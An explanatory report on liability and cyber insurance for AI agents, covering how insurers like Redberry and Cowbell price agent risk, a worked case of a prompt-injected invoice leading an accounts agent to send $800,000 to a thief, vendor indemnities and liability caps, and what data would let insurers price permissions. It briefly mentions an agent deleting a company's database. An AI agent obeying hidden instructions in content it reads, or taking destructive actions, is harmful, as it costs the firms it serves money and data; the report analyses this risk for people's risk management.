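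Neither Cowbell's factors nor CyberCube's list mentions untrusted content. Two agents might each be able to pay up to $10,000 a day, but one pays invoices that staff have already entered in the accounts, while the other reads invoices from anybody who emails them. The second is far easier to attack, yet an underwriter who asked only what the agents could do would charge the same premium for both.

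Redberry, a London company that launched its policy in December 2026, comes closest to basing its price on an agent's permissions. It insures named agents rather than all of a firm's AI use, and bases the premium on each agent's assessed risk. *Redberry launches liability insurance for AI agents* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the company tests agents against 32,000 possible failures. Customers can also pay for a more detailed assessment, which may identify changes that would lower the premium. The article doesn't say whether the tests include prompt injection, how quickly a firm must be able to shut an agent down, or how much a customer could save.

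Redberry's chief executive, Sophia Kalanovska, hopes that insurance will "give firms the confidence to move to greater autonomy". That could be useful if fear is holding back work that is worth the risk. It could also increase losses through moral hazard, because an insured firm has less reason to be careful. A premium that rises with each risky permission reduces this problem, while a flat premium makes it worse.

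An insurer can also reduce moral hazard by supplying the controls itself. The San Francisco startup Harbor, which raised $10 million in October, plans to monitor all of a firm's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk (Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026)). Harbor would have to pay when its controls fail, whereas a vendor that advertises a 99 percent filter loses little when the filter fails.

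It is unclear how closely insurers' choices follow actual losses. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study of 3,054 public AI incidents, which found no cases of model drift, a gradual decline in a model's accuracy. Deepfake fraud was the most common recent problem. Yet insurers claimed to cover drift in seven of the products in Leung and colleagues' catalogue, and deepfake fraud in only three. This suggests that insurers choose what to cover for reasons other than how often problems are observed, although drift may be costing firms money without appearing in public incident reports.

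### One manipulated payment, policy by policy

Suppose a firm's accounts agent reads an invoice that contains hidden instructions and sends $800,000 to a thief. Several of the firm's insurance policies might apply. Leung and colleagues recorded what insurers publicly say about 55 kinds of AI threat, including "goal hijacking", in which an attacker redirects an agent. The table adds the argument the firm would probably have to win under each policy.

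| Policy | Public position on goal hijacking | What the firm would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Covered | An agent that used valid credentials caused a security failure |
| Crime | None | The fraud clause applies when the thief deceives software, not an employee |
| Technology errors and omissions | Silent | A client has a claim against the firm because of the payment |
| Errors and omissions with Berkley's exclusion | Excluded | The claim doesn't depend on the use of AI |

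Cyber insurance looks the most promising, but "covered" here means only that public materials suggest cover. Leung and colleagues give prompt injection as an example of a dispute over the words "unauthorized access to a Computer System". When a thief uses prompt injection to make an agent send money, the thief never logs in, and the agent is authorized to use the payment system. Infosecurity Magazine reports that leading cyber insurers have begun adding text to confirm that a security failure caused by AI still counts as one. This text helps only if the insurer accepts that a security failure occurred.

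The insurer may also pay less than the firm expects. Infosecurity Magazine warns that a policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. The firm would then bear at least $300,000 of the loss.

Crime policies traditionally cover losses when employees fall for a fraudster's instructions. Leung and colleagues describe a dispute over whether AI-generated content counts as "direct" communication under such policies, but here the AI received the message instead of sending it. Some crime insurers may settle the question by excluding AI altogether. Big “I”'s *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance* lists crime policies among those starting to include sweeping AI exclusions.

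Errors and omissions insurance pays when a client blames a firm for bad work, but it wouldn't normally replace the firm's own money. If the firm were a bookkeeper and the agent had sent a client's $800,000, the client could sue and the policy might pay, unless it contained an exclusion like Berkley's.

A policy like Cowbell's avoids most of these arguments because it can directly cover payment losses from manipulation. Leung and colleagues also classed six older AI products, including those from Armilla and AIUC, as covering goal hijacking.

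If the agent had paid a cancelled order by mistake, the crime policy would not apply because there was no thief. The cyber policy might not pay either, since it was written to cover losses caused by intruders. Infosecurity Magazine raises the same doubt about cover for the deletion of PocketOS's database. So the firm needs to know why its agent made the payment. If it didn't keep the invoice and the agent's tool results, it may be unable to prove that an attacker was involved.

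The law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* calls the result "gap risk": each policy covers only part of the problem, and the exclusions overlap. Fenwick suggests that some companies use a captive, an insurance company they own, to fill the gaps. A captive can spread a loss over several years, but the owner still pays for it.

### What vendors' contracts cover

A firm could try to recover its loss from the company that supplied the model. The terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud include indemnities, or promises to cover certain legal claims against a customer. Leung and colleagues describe these as partial protection against claims about intellectual property and the model's output, provided the customer has followed the provider's terms. The indemnities would help a firm facing a copyright lawsuit over text its agent had written, but they don't appear to cover money the agent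 sent to a thief.

Leung and colleagues explain that providers keep indemnities narrow because they won't accept open-ended liability for whatever their customers build. A provider doesn't choose the permissions, so if it promised to cover every injection, a customer could connect an agent to its bank account and the open internet and leave the provider to pay for the losses. But the provider also controls how well the model resists injection, and if it pays for few of the losses, it has less reason to improve that resistance.

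Business software contracts also commonly cap a vendor's total liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. Suppose a company pays $60,000 a year for a model under such a contract and loses $5 million through a prompt injection. It could recover at most $60,000, or 1.2 percent of the loss, even if it proved the vendor was at fault. The cap depends on how much the customer spends, so it would be the same whether the agent held two permissions or three.

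Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, shows that a vendor can accept more liability with an insurer's support. The vendor guarantees its customers that an AI system will perform to a set standard, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. The price depends on the volume of use, and each guarantee has a limit. This works for accuracy, which a customer can measure. Leung and colleagues found no public aiSure position on goal hijacking, where an agent may perform perfectly for months until an attacker finds wording that redirects it.

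### Whether the price follows the permissions

Insurers mostly seem to grant or refuse cover for AI as a whole in ordinary policies. Leung and colleagues concluded that current AI policies "do not appear to price configuration risk directly". Their evidence ended in May 2026, before Cowbell and Redberry launched their policies, so the conclusion may already be slightly out of date. Redberry says it varies its premiums with risk. Cowbell collects the information it would need to do the same, but it could use that information only to reject applicants.

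Outsiders can't easily check whether Cowbell charges less for a safer permission set. US insurers generally have to file their standard policies and rates with state regulators, but Cowbell sells its policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which exempts it from most of these requirements. That leaves Cowbell free to offer such a discount, but nobody else could look it up.

A broker could test whether an insurer prices an agent's permissions without waiting for claims. It could request several quotes for the same firm, agent and coverage limit, changing only one permission each time. If the quote fell when the agent lost access to mail from outsiders, the insurer would be pricing that permission. If the quote stayed the same, or the insurer refused to cover one version, the insurer would not be pricing it.

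A company that limits its agent's largest possible loss to $1 million can already benefit by buying a $1 million policy instead of a $5 million one, and the underwriter doesn't have to know anything about the agent. Withholding untrusted content from the agent makes an attack less likely, but the insurer needs evidence of how much less.

Claims data could supply that evidence if insurers recorded every customer's permission set, including those that never make a claim. Suppose 1 percent of firms whose agents hold all three permissions make a claim each year, compared with 0.5 percent of firms that withhold one. To detect the difference with the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of success, an insurer would need about

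n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 4,700 firms

in each group for a year. It would then expect about 47 claims from the first group and 23 from the second. A small insurer might need a decade to collect this much data, so insurers would probably have to pool their records. If many of the firms used the same model, they would need more data still.

Even a reliable discount wouldn't measure exactly how much safer a firm would become by withholding a permission. Firms that restrict their agents probably also keep better backups and check their accounts more often. An insurer can charge these firms less without knowing which habit prevents the losses. But if a firm withheld a permission and changed nothing else, its risk might fall by less than its premium.
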